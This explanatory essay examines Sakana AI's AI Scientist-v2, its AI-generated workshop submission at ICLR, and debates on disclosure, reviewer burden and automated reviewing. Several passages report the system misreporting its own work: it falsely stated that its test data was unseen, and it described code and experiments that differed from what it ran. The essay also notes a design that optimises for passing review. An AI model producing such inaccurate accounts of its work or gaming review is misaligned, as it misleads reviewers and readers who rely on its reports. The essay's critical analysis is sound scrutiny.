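# Yutaro Yamada and co-authors on norms for AI-generated science and peer review

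## What did Yamada and his co-authors submit to peer review, and under what conditions?

The AI Scientist-v2 is a software system that takes a broad topic and produces a complete machine learning paper, including the experiments. Early in 2025 its developers, Yutaro Yamada and seven co-authors, submitted three of its papers to peer review, in which researchers in the field judge a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. The papers went to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. They have since used the experiment to argue for common rules on AI-generated papers, meaning papers whose ideas, experiments and text all come from an AI system, with humans at most choosing among its outputs.

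Yamada and his co-authors have described the experiment three times, and the descriptions do not quite match. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company where Yamada works, first announced it in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). A technical report by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) followed in April of that year. *Nature* published the journal article, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in March 2026. The report and the article have the same eight authors, listed in a different order.

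### The authors and their roles

Yamada has a doctorate in statistics and data science from Yale, according to the biography for his workshop talk, *The AI Scientist-v2*. According to the technical report's contribution statement, he co-led the project, coded the system's core search procedure, and read many candidate papers to select the submissions. He led the writing with Robert Tjarko Lange and Cong Lu.

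People other than Yamada handled most of the project's external dealings. Lange organised communication with the workshop. Cong Lu wrote and led the ethics application, which Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia oversaw. David Ha oversaw public communication. Shengran Hu helped with the experiments and the ethics application, Jakob Foerster of Oxford gave advice, and Chris Lu had built the first working version of the system. The positions on norms that came out of the project are therefore collective rather than Yamada's personal programme.

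They are also partly the positions of a company, Sakana AI, which had an obvious interest in a good result. Lu and colleagues declare that six of the eight authors are its employees or consultants. Clune receives no payment from the company, and the University of British Columbia reviewed and approved the arrangements under its conflict of interest policies.

### How the workshop reviewed papers

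In computer science, conferences are the main outlet for finished research. Authors upload a manuscript without their names to OpenReview, the website that ICLR and similar conferences use to handle submissions. The organisers assign it to a few reviewers. The review is double-blind because the authors don't learn the reviewers' names either. Each reviewer writes a report and gives a score; on the scale used here, 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold and 7 meant a good paper. In the main track, the conference's selective programme of finished papers, authors can then respond to the criticisms. A more senior person reads everything and writes a meta-review, the final judgement on the paper.

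A workshop is a smaller meeting beside the main conference, for shorter and more preliminary work. This one, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), exists to discuss surprising and negative results, as its organisers explain in ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*. It took submissions of up to four pages. ICBINB's *Reviewer guidelines* asked reviewers to judge rigour, novelty, clarity and fit with the theme. Authors could not reply to the reviewers. That suited The AI Scientist-v2, which cannot do so, as Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a version of the *Nature* article with its supplement.

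The system writes research proposals and searches the literature to check that they are new. It then writes and runs experiment code as a branching search, trying several versions of a program in parallel, marking the failures for repair and refining the ones that work. The search has four stages, from a first prototype to tests that remove one component at a time, and the best version from each stage is carried into the next. The system then drafts the paper, while a model that can read images checks the figures. A run took at most 15 hours.

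The journal article is unreliable on which language models did this work. Lu and colleagues describe a configuration with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but both companies released those models after the workshop's reviews were due. The models in the 2025 report, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing the code and GPT-4o for giving feedback, were available in time.

### The conditions of the experiment

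The authors obtained permission from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers. Because the reviewers were human subjects, the study also needed approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the university committee that checks research on people. The University of British Columbia's board approved it under protocol number H24-02652. The authors submitted to no other venue, and after talking to the organisers they settled on three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers, according to Sakana AI.

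The organisers told reviewers in the ICBINB guidelines that they had included three AI-generated papers among the 43 submissions, as a "small experiment" approved by ICLR's workshop chairs. Reviewers could opt out of reviewing such papers by email until 11 February 2025, and reviews were due on 28 February. The organisers presumably wrote the notice after submissions closed on 6 February, since they already knew the total, which would have left reviewers at most about five days to opt out. Nobody told reviewers which papers were AI-generated.

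This is close to ordinary double-blind review, but reviewers in a normal year have no reason to wonder whether a machine wrote a submission. The warning may have made reviewers wary of every paper, including those written by humans. The opt-out may have had the opposite effect by removing the people most hostile to AI-generated work. Both effects are guesses, and neither seems large enough to overturn the result.

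As a last condition, the authors, the organisers and ICLR's leadership agreed in advance that the papers would be withdrawn and kept out of the published record, since the research community had not yet decided whether it wanted them there. Without this agreement, an accepted paper would have been public within days of its reviews, because ICLR required workshops to post their accepted papers on OpenReview by 5 March 2025.

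### Where humans chose

Yamada and his co-authors describe the three papers as entirely the system's work, and nobody edited the text, code or results of the chosen manuscripts. However, people did make choices at several points, which Yamada and his colleagues explain in some detail.

They first gave the system the workshop's theme, copied from its website, and it returned about twenty ideas, all on core machine learning topics. They then changed the prompt to ask for real-world applications, in fields such as agriculture, finance and public health, and got about twenty more. They picked two ideas from the first batch and one from the second, looking for fit with the theme, interest and variety. For each idea, they ran the full system several times from different random starting points and submitted the best manuscript.

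For one paper, on detecting crop pests, the authors also downloaded an image dataset by hand and cut it to a tenth of its size, because the system still struggled to fetch such data itself. This doesn't quite fit their statement that everything after the choice of topic ran "without any human intervention or editing".

They defend the selection by comparing it to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. Lu and colleagues add that without filtering, the same three papers would still have appeared, but among many others and at a greater total cost. This seems right to me as an answer to the charge that humans secretly did the science, because choosing a manuscript doesn't change what it says.

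[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "As an answer to the charge that humans secretly did the science, this holds: picking a manuscript puts no words in it."]

One success in three submissions doesn't measure the system's success rate, because people had already discarded more than thirty ideas and all but one run of each idea they kept. Yamada and his co-authors accept this. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes peer review, and they left measuring how often it does so for later work.

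Lu and colleagues also list correct code among their selection criteria, but they cannot have applied this criterion strictly. One submission, on how wrong labels in training data affect a model's confidence, discusses the effect of a correction method called temperature scaling. In their own check, Lu and colleagues found that the system had written the code for this method but never used it.

### The scores

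In the successful paper, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", the system trained a neural network on arithmetic expressions and added a penalty for large changes in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty was meant to make the network better at combining familiar parts into new expressions. It did not, and it sometimes made training worse.

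Three reviewers gave the successful paper 6, 7 and 6, a mean of 6.33, which placed it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers fell short. Yamada and colleagues reproduce two reviews of the label paper, and both reviewers gave it a 3, a clear rejection. The pest paper received 3, 7 and 4. One reviewer scored it as high as any reviewer scored the successful paper, while another rejected it outright, so a single score is weak evidence and a mean of three is only somewhat better.

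Yamada and his co-authors also reviewed the papers themselves, no more favorably than the peer reviewers had. They considered the first a borderline accept for the workshop, rated the other two 3 out of 10 by workshop standards, and judged none good enough for the main track. Sakana AI was more generous in its announcement, suggesting that all three might qualify for a workshop, but the detailed ratings are a better guide.

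The bar for acceptance was also fairly low. Lu and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 70% for the workshop, against 32% for ICLR's main track. A workshop on negative results also rewards well-described failures, which many venues would not, and one reviewer praised the paper for how well it suited the theme. Sakana AI defends the choice of workshop by arguing that science needs more outlets for negative findings, which is fair, but this does not make the result easier to apply to the main track.

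### What "accepted" means here

The organisers never formally accepted the paper. They knew the authors would withdraw it and wrote no meta-review. In a footnote, Sakana AI defines passing peer review as an average reviewer score above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and concedes that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper. Lu and colleagues later reported that the organisers thought they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

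Rough arithmetic supports the organisers. The top 45% of 43 submissions is about nineteen papers, and a 70% acceptance rate leaves room for about thirty. Still, decisions do not always follow scores. Sakana AI mentions that ICLR's Tiny Papers track accepted another group's partly AI-generated papers even though the reviewers had, on average, recommended rejection.

Unlike The AI Scientist-v2's papers, those by Carl, a rival system from the company Autoscience, went through meta-review at ICLR workshops, and three of four were accepted, according to R&D World. Autoscience acknowledged minor human edits to the citations and formatting of one full-length paper. Carl therefore has a stronger claim to acceptance than The AI Scientist-v2, but a weaker claim to having written its papers entirely by itself.

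### Where the accounts differ

The most serious discrepancy concerns what the reviewers knew. In their technical report, Yamada and colleagues write that reviewers learned in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated, but a few lines later that reviewers heard of the experiment "only after peer review". Taken literally, the second statement is wrong, because the organisers' notice used the word "experiment" and set an opt-out date more than two weeks before reviews were due.

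A narrower reading would fit both statements. The notice did not name The AI Scientist-v2 or Sakana AI, identify the three papers, or mention the planned withdrawal, so reviewers may have learned those details only later. The authors contacted the successful paper's reviewers afterwards to ask permission to publish their reports; two agreed and one did not answer. However, the authors never explain the sentence this way, and only the advance notice is independently documented.

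The accounts also differ on which papers the authors had promised to withdraw. The technical report says the arrangement covered "any accepted" manuscripts, while Lu and colleagues write that they had decided in advance to withdraw all the submissions, whatever the outcome. These versions are compatible, because a promise to withdraw every paper includes any that were accepted. Sakana AI had already described the broader agreement in its announcement, saying that all the AI-generated papers would be removed from consideration after review and that the organisers would reject them automatically.

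## What norms do the authors argue for, and do their arguments hold?

Yamada and his co-authors have scattered their views on norms across the ethics passages of their papers and Sakana AI's announcements, a few sentences at a time. Yamada also raised the subject in a talk at the ICBINB workshop. In the talk's abstract, he argues that the experiment shows an "urgent need for community norms and transparency", because an influx of AI-generated papers could damage peer review. He writes as "we" even there, so it is hard to separate his own view from the group's.

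Taken together, the texts contain five positions:

1. Anyone who makes an AI-generated paper public should label it clearly. Yamada and colleagues asked for this in April 2025 "in any public arena". They later gave as a reason that dishonest scientists could use the system as a shortcut.
2. Researchers should test such papers in real peer review, but only in small samples and with permission from the people who run the review. Sakana AI argues that science needs to know how good AI research is, and that this is one of the best ways to find out.
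3. Such papers should stay out of the scientific record until the research community has standards for disclosing and evaluating them. Otherwise the first publication would set a precedent that nobody had discussed.
4. The community must decide what authors have to disclose, and when. The authors want as much transparency as possible, but they ask whether reviewers should first judge the science on its merits.
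5. AI science must not become a way to game peer review or inflate CVs, because passing review would then mean little.

### How the positions developed

The demand for labels is the oldest and dates from *The AI Scientist* (2024). In that paper, Chris Lu and five colleagues, not yet including Yamada, described the first version of the system. They wanted every paper and review that AI had substantially generated to be labeled as such. They also warned that automated submissions could overwhelm reviewers, and that a system with access to robotic laboratories might create dangerous viruses or poisons without anyone intending it.

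The 2025 workshop experiment led the authors to take positions on permission, withdrawal and the timing of disclosure. They also became more worried about peer review being gamed. In March, Sakana AI warned against systems whose sole purpose is to pass peer review, and in April Yamada and colleagues added a concern about "unscrupulous scientists" inflating their CVs.

In the March 2026 *Nature* article, Yamada and colleagues list further concerns: systems that reuse other people's ideas without credit, the loss of scientists' jobs, and unethical or dangerous experiments. The concern about experiments dates from 2024, and its wording in the supplement is now milder, with "dangerous substances" replacing viruses and poisons.

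Yamada and colleagues discuss credit further in the supplement. They point out that a human who unknowingly repeats an old idea will often hear about it from colleagues at a talk, while an AI system has fewer such chances. They suggest more literature checks, or feedback from people during the process. They also report the reverse case, in which the system proposed an idea that a human team later pursued independently, carried out better, and published in *Physica D*. They ask only that society urgently consider the effect on jobs. They have not yet proposed a rule for either concern.

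The condition for publication has also changed. In March 2025, Sakana AI explained the withdrawal by saying that scientists had not decided *whether* they wanted AI-generated papers in the same venues as human ones. A year later, in *Nature*, Yamada and colleagues were waiting for standards of disclosure and evaluation. In setting this narrower condition, they take for granted that publication will follow once the standards exist.

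### Labels, watermarks and the code licence

When the *Nature* article appeared, Sakana AI announced that it watermarks all its AI-generated papers and recommended that others do the same. A watermark can be a visible stamp on the page or a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. The company's stated aim is to make the papers' origin clear, which suggests its watermark is visible. Anyone with a paper's source file can delete a visible stamp, so it helps readers only when the author is honest. Yamada and colleagues more or less concede this when they write that transparency depends on scientists' honesty and on organisations that police the dishonest.

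The three workshop submissions cannot have carried a visible watermark during review, or the reviewers would have known which papers were AI-generated. This is consistent with the labelling rule, which applies to public arenas, because a manuscript under review is not public. But the rule therefore does not cover peer review, where the question of disclosure is hardest.

A licence could turn the recommendation into an obligation for people who use the released code, but accounts of the licence conflict. In *Nature*, Yamada and colleagues say that both versions of the system's code are under the Apache License 2.0, an open-source licence that does not require users to disclose AI use in their papers. According to hoangyell's *AI Scientist-v2*, a blogger's guide to the software, the second version has a custom licence, the "AI Scientist Source Code License". Skila AI, which runs a directory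 of software projects, adds that any paper made with the code must disclose that AI created it, and that the developers supply the wording.

Users of The AI Scientist-v2 probably do have to disclose, since two independent descriptions of a specific clause are hard to dismiss. Sakana AI may have changed the licence at some point, which would explain the conflict. The obligation would still bind only people who use this code, not a competitor who builds a similar system from scratch, and a conference cannot enforce someone else's licence.

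### What a full label would contain

The authors call the successful paper entirely AI-generated. This accurately describes who wrote it, but it doesn't disclose that the paper was the best of several attempts at one of the few ideas that people had picked. Without that information, a reader who sees "AI-generated" on a decent paper will naturally take it as typical of the system.

A label for that paper might read:

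> This paper is AI-generated. The AI Scientist-v2, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and other language models, produced the idea, code, experiments, figures and text. People supplied the workshop's theme, chose this idea and two others from about forty, and chose this manuscript from [number] complete runs. Nobody edited the code, results or text. [Names] checked the code on [date] and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data.

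The number of runs is blank because Yamada and colleagues mention only "multiple" runs when they describe the selection. The last sentence, which would be the most useful line on the label for most readers, comes from their own inspection of the code. An overlap that large is a serious flaw in a paper about generalisation, because a network can do well on test examples it saw in training without having learned to generalise.

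Shorter labels can also separate the roles of people and machines. The Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute where Clune is a faculty member, ends its blog post *The AI Scientist* (2026) with the line "Created by AI, edited by humans, about AI". AI agents wrote the first draft and staff revised it. That label is enough for a blog post, but a scientific paper needs more because its readers have to decide how far to trust the results.

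### Disclosure before or after review

In March 2025 Sakana AI promised to say more about disclosure in a forthcoming paper. The technical report came out a month later and contains one sentence on whether reviewers should judge the work on its merits first. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Yamada and colleagues raise the question again and still do not answer it.

Under one arrangement, authors disclose AI's role in a paper before review. Reviewers can then decline the paper, or look harder for the errors AI systems tend to make, such as false citations and code that does not match the text. But a reviewer may also mark down a sound paper because AI wrote it, and authors who expect that have a reason to hide AI's role.

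The alternative is to disclose that a paper is AI-generated after the reviews are in. Reviewers score the work without knowing its origin, so honest authors are not penalised at that stage. But the reviewers have spent time on an AI-generated paper without agreeing to it. The organisers must still decide what to do with a well-reviewed paper once they learn its origin, and if they can reject it for that reason, late disclosure only delays the prejudice.

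The case for judging merit first depends on how prejudiced reviewers are against AI-generated papers, and the authors offer no evidence on this. Their experiment could not have measured the prejudice, because every reviewer received the same general warning and none knew which papers the system had written. Organisers could measure it by giving the same AI-generated papers to two groups of reviewers and telling only one group that AI wrote them.

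The experiment offers some evidence on the other side. In the successful paper, the system had applied its training penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the input symbols. The manuscript didn't make this clear, and Yamada and colleagues worried that readers would think the penalty acted on the hidden states, the network's running memory of what it has read. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 did describe it as a penalty on the hidden state, and so does the authors' digest of the reviews.

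So the reviewers praised an experiment that the system had not run. Reviewers can judge a paper on its merits only if the text describes the work, and they normally trust the people who did the work on this. Human authors make such mistakes too, but they usually know what their code does and can answer questions about it. Here nobody knew what the code did until the team read it.

It is less clear that earlier disclosure would have caught the mistake. The reviewers missed it despite the organisers' advance warning, though knowing that a particular paper was AI-generated might have made them ask for its code. On balance, the case for telling reviewers beforehand is stronger, at least while systems make errors that are visible only in the code. Organisers who worry that disclosure would prejudice reviewers can measure its effect.

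The workshop's general warning was a compromise between early and late disclosure, and it worked with three known papers. At a venue where any submission might be AI-generated, a general warning would add nothing to what reviewers already assume.

### Does withdrawal avoid a precedent?

Withdrawing this paper meant that no ICLR workshop published it as an ordinary contribution, so nobody can cite it as a case where organisers knowingly accepted a fully AI-generated paper from this team. This matters because conference organisers look to each other's past decisions.

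Anyone can still read or cite the successful paper. Sakana AI posted all three manuscripts online with its own reviews, and Yamada and colleagues reprinted them in their technical report. The manuscripts also appear in the supplement to the *Nature* article, as evidence in a study by human authors rather than as publications in their own right.

The authors also publicised the result as a milestone. Sakana AI called it, to its knowledge, the first fully AI-generated paper to pass ordinary scientific peer review. In the *Nature* article, Yamada and colleagues drop the claim to be first and present the paper as an example, though Sakana AI repeated the claim when announcing the article. An editorial that appears to come from *Nature*, reprinted as The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions* (2026), shows that the editors were interested in how the work was done, not in its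 finding. Other teams could reasonably conclude that getting an AI-generated paper through review will bring them attention, whatever the paper contains.

Sakana AI released the code for the first version in 2024 and for the second in April 2025, when the standards that the authors were waiting for did not yet exist. Anyone with suitable hardware can now produce papers and submit them without asking permission. Releasing the code does let other researchers inspect the system and check the authors' claims. Keeping it private might not have delayed others by much, because the system runs on commercial language models that anyone can pay to use. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, Aaron Schein, one of the ICBINB organisers, said that nobody will be able to take away the power to generate such papers.

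Yamada and his co-authors withheld one paper to avoid setting a precedent, but then released the means of making thousands, so withholding it protected little beyond the formal record. Their procedure is probably the more useful precedent. They asked the organisers, obtained ethics approval, warned the reviewers and gave up the publication, and still got their result, so later teams cannot excuse skipping these steps by calling them impractical.

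### Permission, small samples and gaming

The argument for requiring permission is sound. Reviewers volunteer to help colleagues, and a team that secretly uses them as test subjects abuses their goodwill. Limiting the number of papers is also considerate, but so few papers cannot show how good AI research typically is.

The authors' case for real peer review is better than their own publicity suggests. Sakana AI considers their Automated Reviewer, a language model that combines five machine-written reviews into one decision, as reliable as human reviewers. But Yamada and colleagues report that it accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected in the years up to 2024, and 52% of those rejected in 2025. The comparable figure for people is 17%, from an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. The comparison is rough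 because the submissions differed, but a reviewer that accepts about half the rejected papers cannot replace human judgement of AI-generated work.

Their stand against gaming is harder to reconcile with the system's design. Yamada and colleagues reproduce its instructions for generating ideas, which call for proposals that lead to papers "publishable at top ML conferences". The developers also wrote instructions for the format of particular workshops, chose the manuscripts most likely to do well, and used review scores as the main measure of success. These choices encourage papers that please reviewers, which is not quite the same as encouraging good science.

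The authors can fairly reply that peer review is the test human researchers face, and that none of them gained a workshop publication from the experiment, although they did gain an article in *Nature* for building and testing the system. But they don't specify what kinds of gaming a conference should forbid or how to detect them. Their promise to keep exchanging views with other researchers is sensible, but it is not yet a norm.

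### Discoveries and human scrutiny

These positions reflect a broader view of what science is for. Sakana AI cares more about whether AI research benefits people, for example by curing diseases, than about how it compares with human research. Clune expects a short period of "slop and garbage", as he told Scientific American, followed by AI systems that are far better at science than people, with humans curating the results.

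Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, disagrees about where this work should lead. She told Scientific American that she sees no real novelty in the team's approach, and that the future lies in interaction between humans and AI agents, "where the human can scrutinize and contribute to the process".

The two sides are closer on the near term than they seem, and they disagree mainly about what happens when the systems improve. Yamada and colleagues expect systems like theirs to work alongside human researchers at first, and they advise readers to treat the generated papers as hints to follow up rather than findings to accept at face value.

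Some results can be checked without knowing how anyone reached them, such as whether a drug helps patients in a trial. The authors are right that origin matters little for these results. But the main claim of the successful workshop paper depended on what the code did. The text described this misleadingly, and three reviewers at the end of the process did not notice. Someone who had followed the experiment as it ran would have been much more likely to notice. Liakata therefore has the better argument for work of this kind, and it will remain good as long as checking a finished paper is harder than watching it being made.

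## Who bears the cost of checking AI-generated papers?

The AI Scientist-v2 can produce a complete paper in about 15 hours for around $140, according to an estimate Jeff Clune gave Scientific American. Unpaid conference reviewers then have to judge whether the paper is any good. TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025) cites a *Nature* survey in which 40% of academics reported spending two to four hours on a single review. At that rate, three reviews per paper take six to twelve hours of expert time. At a notional $50 an hour, the reviewing would cost two to four times as much as producing the paper.

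The $140 covers one run, so it understates the cost of the three submissions, each of which was the best of several runs. It also leaves out the hours the team spent reading manuscripts to choose them. Yamada and colleagues point out that they could have skipped this step by sending every generated paper to peer review, "which we did not want to do". Because the team did this reading first, the workshop's reviewers had only three of the papers to read.

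The slow pace of human research has always done some of this filtering. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a graduate student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. Someone who spends that long on a paper cannot submit many and has good reason to check each one first. A thousand runs of The AI Scientist-v2 would cost about $140,000, and reviewing the results would take 6,000 to 12,000 hours.

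Conferences have little spare capacity to check AI-generated papers. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid main-track submissions in 2025 and had 20,518 reviewers, according to *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025). At three reviews per paper, each reviewer already had about three papers to read. Clune told Scientific American that peer review systems "are going to have to deal with" the poor papers he expects in the short term. He is probably right, but that would leave the extra work to reviewers.

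### Permission and free labour

Yamada and his co-authors kept the burden small by submitting only three papers, a number they had agreed with the organisers. The papers received at least eight reviews. At the survey's rate of two to four hours per review, eight reviews would take 16 to 32 hours, but these probably took less because the papers were only four pages long.

Even so, one can argue that the experiment wasted reviewers' time. Reviews normally help authors improve their work and help organisers decide what to present. Here the system could not learn from the comments, and the researchers had promised to withdraw the papers whatever the reviewers thought. The reviews served only to measure the system, and much of the benefit went to the company that built it.

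Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at UC San Diego, complained more broadly about AI scientist papers that spring. He wrote that their makers were using peer review to test their systems, though "no one consented to providing this free labor". This is not quite fair to Sakana AI, which asked the organisers first. But TechCrunch overstates what the company did when it reports that Sakana obtained the reviewers' consent. Reviewers received a notice and could opt out, so the organisers counted silence as agreement.

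Organisers could also refuse. Ashwinee Panda, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Maryland who was organising another ICLR workshop, said Sakana AI had asked to run the experiment there and the organisers had turned it down.

Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, also had papers from their AI systems, Zochi and Carl, accepted at ICLR workshops in 2025. An ICLR spokesperson confirmed to TechCrunch that neither company had told the conference's leaders beforehand or obtained the reviewers' consent. Intology then advertised its "unanimously positive reviews" on X. People had also contributed to Carl's papers to varying degrees, according to Undark (2026), so the reviewers were unknowingly assessing a mixture of human and machine work.

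Intology later got a Zochi paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. In the announcement, reposted as *zochi publishes a paper*, the company called Zochi the first AI system to pass peer review independently at a conference of that rank. But Scientific American reports that people verified the results before submission and handled the correspondence with reviewers. That weakens the claim of independence, but it also means that Intology took on some of the checking itself.

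Yamada and his co-authors wanted to show that their system could write a paper alone, so they could reject a manuscript with errors but could not correct one. Any experiment designed to demonstrate full autonomy has this problem, and reviewers receive the uncorrected errors.

Alexander Doria, co-founder of the AI company Pleias, proposed that a regulated company or public agency should evaluate AI-generated studies for a fee, using researchers "fully compensated for their time". For an experiment as small as this one, the developers could have paid the reviewers themselves. To avoid revealing which papers were AI-generated, they would have had to pay for the reviews of all 43 submissions, which would have cost about $26,000 at four hours per review and $50 an hour. That is a modest sum for a company, and paying it would have addressed most of the complaint about free labour.

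### The flaw in the successful paper

The successful paper shows how much a review can miss. Its arithmetic experiment works only if the test expressions are new to the network. The system falsely wrote that its 200 test expressions were "not seen during training".

The program that made the data puts an operator between two digits from 1 to 9. This allows 9 × 9 = 81 expressions per operator, or 162 with addition and multiplication. The program draws 1,000 training expressions and 200 test expressions at random from these and does not prevent the two sets from overlapping. Yamada and colleagues noticed this when they read the code. They generated the data ten times with those two operators and reported that on average about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

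The real overlap is almost certainly higher. The chance that a given expression never appears in 1,000 draws from 162 is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so the training data would include about 99.8% of the test questions. The 57% figure probably comes from counting repeated test expressions only once, since 200 draws produce about 115 different expressions, and 115 divided by 200 is 57%. Using all four arithmetic operators would increase the pool to 324 expressions, but the overlap would still be about 95%.

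With an overlap this large, the baseline's accuracy of about 84% and the penalty's failure to improve it are only weak evidence about generalisation. A penalty that discouraged memorising might even lower the score on this test while helping the network with truly new expressions. The experiment therefore does not support the paper's negative conclusion, though that conclusion could still be true.

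Neither of the two published reviews mentions the overlap. To find it, a reviewer would have to know Python, open the right function and think to count the possible expressions. This might take only a few minutes with the code at hand, but reviewers work mainly from the manuscript. The examples there, "3+4" and "7*2", could have made an alert reader suspicious, since there are few expressions of that kind. However, the system also wrote about nested expressions, which its data did not contain, so the task sounded more varied than it was.

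The reviewers also missed things that they could have found without the code. One criticised the paper for testing only one type of network and wondered whether a transformer would do better because of its attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input. The appendix has no transformer, but it tests a simpler network and a version of the original with attention added. There is also an obvious contradiction between the appendix's chart, which shows the network with attention reaching 100% accuracy, and its text, which describes that network's performance as similar to the baseline's. The other reviewer recommended acceptance but chose a low confidence rating, defined as quite likely having misunderstood central parts of the paper.

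ICLR's 2027 author guidelines allow appendices of any length, even in the main track, and do not require reviewers to read them, so it would be harsh to blame reviewers who do not. The rule sensibly protects volunteers, but an AI system can easily fill an appendix with experiments, and possibly nobody will look at them.

Some bad papers are quick to reject. On the research blog Idle Words (2025), a reviewer who marked up one of Sakana AI's manuscripts called it "completely terrible" and said it was the fastest review they had ever written. Papers with plausible text and a broken experiment take longer to check. Yamada conceded in the abstract of his workshop talk that "verifying AI outputs is time-intensive". The people who run the system are better placed than reviewers to check its output, because they have the code and can discard a paper before anyone else has to read it.

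### Could an automated reviewer take over?

A conference with too many submissions might turn to a tool like the Automated Reviewer, although Yamada and his co-authors use it to score their own system's papers and do not propose it as a way to reduce conferences' workload. Its main result is encouraging, with a balanced accuracy of 0.66 on ICLR papers from 2025, the same as the human figure from NeurIPS. Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer would also accept and the share of rejected papers that it would also reject.

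Behind the equal averages are opposite errors, as the figures that Yamada and colleagues report make clear:

| | Accepts papers that were rejected | Rejects papers that were accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 52% | 17% | 0.66 |
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 0.66 |

Of a thousand weak papers, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 520 at these rates, and human committees would accept about 170. It is therefore poorly suited to making final decisions when many weak papers are submitted, but it could be more useful as a first filter. It would spare human reviewers about 480 of the thousand but would also reject one good paper in six.

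These numbers are only a rough guide, since the two samples come from different conferences and years, and Yamada and colleagues say the comparison "is not exact". The Automated Reviewer was also more lenient than ICLR, which had accepted about 44% of the papers in the 2025 sample. The Automated Reviewer's error rates imply that it accepted about 66%. A stricter threshold would let fewer weak papers through but reject more good ones.

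AI-generated papers also may not resemble the human papers that ICLR rejects. In one of the *Nature* article's experiments, the Automated Reviewer gave the system's papers average scores of roughly 3 to 4 out of 10, so it might reject more than half of them.

A determined submitter could get around screening with the Automated Reviewer. Yamada and his co-authors have released its code, so anyone can run it on a batch of generated papers and submit only those that pass. A conference using the same tool would then catch very few of them. The Automated Reviewer also reads only the manuscript, not the code behind it, so it would have been no more likely than the human reviewers to find the overlap in the successful paper.

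### Making authors carry the burden

Since neither volunteers nor software can reliably take on the work of checking, some conferences have begun to shift it back to authors. NeurIPS did so most directly in 2026, in its position paper track, which publishes arguments about the field. Authors could use AI in their research, but they had to write the paper themselves and could use AI only to copy-edit it. The track's chairs explain in a post for NeurIPS (2026) that submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work, imposing it on reviewers".

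The chairs screened 969 submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram divides a paper into passages, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. A paper's score is the share of its passages that Pangram flags. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 273 submissions received the maximum score. The chairs worried that Pangram might flag a long passage for a small amount of AI text, so they switched to passages of about 100 words. This cut the share of papers scoring at least 0.9 from 42.7% to 12.7%.

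They then combined the scores with other evidence:

| Pangram score | Further condition | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | None | Desk rejection | 77 |
| 0.8 or more | An author had another desk rejection, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one above this score | Desk rejection | 79 |
| 0.5 or more | Authors denied using AI or left the declaration out | Desk rejection | 22 |
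| 0.8 to 0.9 | None | Proof required | 123 |

The chairs rejected the 178 papers in the first three groups without an ordinary right of appeal. The other 123 would also be rejected unless their authors supplied, by 15 June 2026, a version history showing the paper before and after AI edited it and an analysis showing that the edits had added no new substance. Total rejections would therefore be between 178 and 301, or up to 31% of submissions.

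The chairs' tests of the detector, Pangram, were small. They had ChatGPT write ten position papers, and only seven scored 0.9 or more when Pangram scored shorter passages, so some fully generated papers would escape automatic rejection. They also took one passage from each of ten papers published in 2022 and had a language model edit it in various ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden edits and none of the permitted ones, but a test with no errors in ten cases cannot rule out a true error rate as high as about 26%.

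Better evidence comes from 159 papers accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. None scored as high as 0.5, which makes an error rate above about 2% unlikely. The chairs also cite audits that found a rate below 0.1%. Entirely human papers from that period were evidently at little risk of being wrongly flagged as AI-written, but people who now read chatbot prose every day may have started to write a little like it.

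The more serious objection concerns authors who did all the thinking, had AI rewrite their sentences and then checked every line. A detector responds to a paper's wording, which doesn't show whose ideas the paper contains. The chairs admit that such authors are "often indistinguishable" from those who broke the rule, and argue that the research community should not have to bear the burden of telling them apart.

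This is reasonable if the authors get a chance to show their drafts, but it is harder to defend for the 79 papers in the second group. Authors whose paper scored 0.85 would normally be asked for proof, but they lost that opportunity if one of them had a different paper rejected. That rejection is weak evidence about who wrote the paper that scored 0.85.

Enforcement also takes human time. For its 2026 conference, ICLR screened submissions for invented references with software that raised many false alarms, for example over foreign titles that authors had translated into English. At least three people checked each paper with flagged references before the organisers rejected the confirmed cases. A rule about prose also doesn't prevent flawed experiments, since a person could have written up the arithmetic study in their own words with the same overlap between training and test data.

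Limiting how many papers each author can submit doesn't require detecting which ones are AI-generated. ICLR's 2027 guidelines allow each author at most 20 papers, of which only one may have no author who has published at a recognised venue. If authors exceed a limit, the organisers reject papers at random until everyone complies. The organisers justify the limits by citing the strain that growing submissions put on reviewing.

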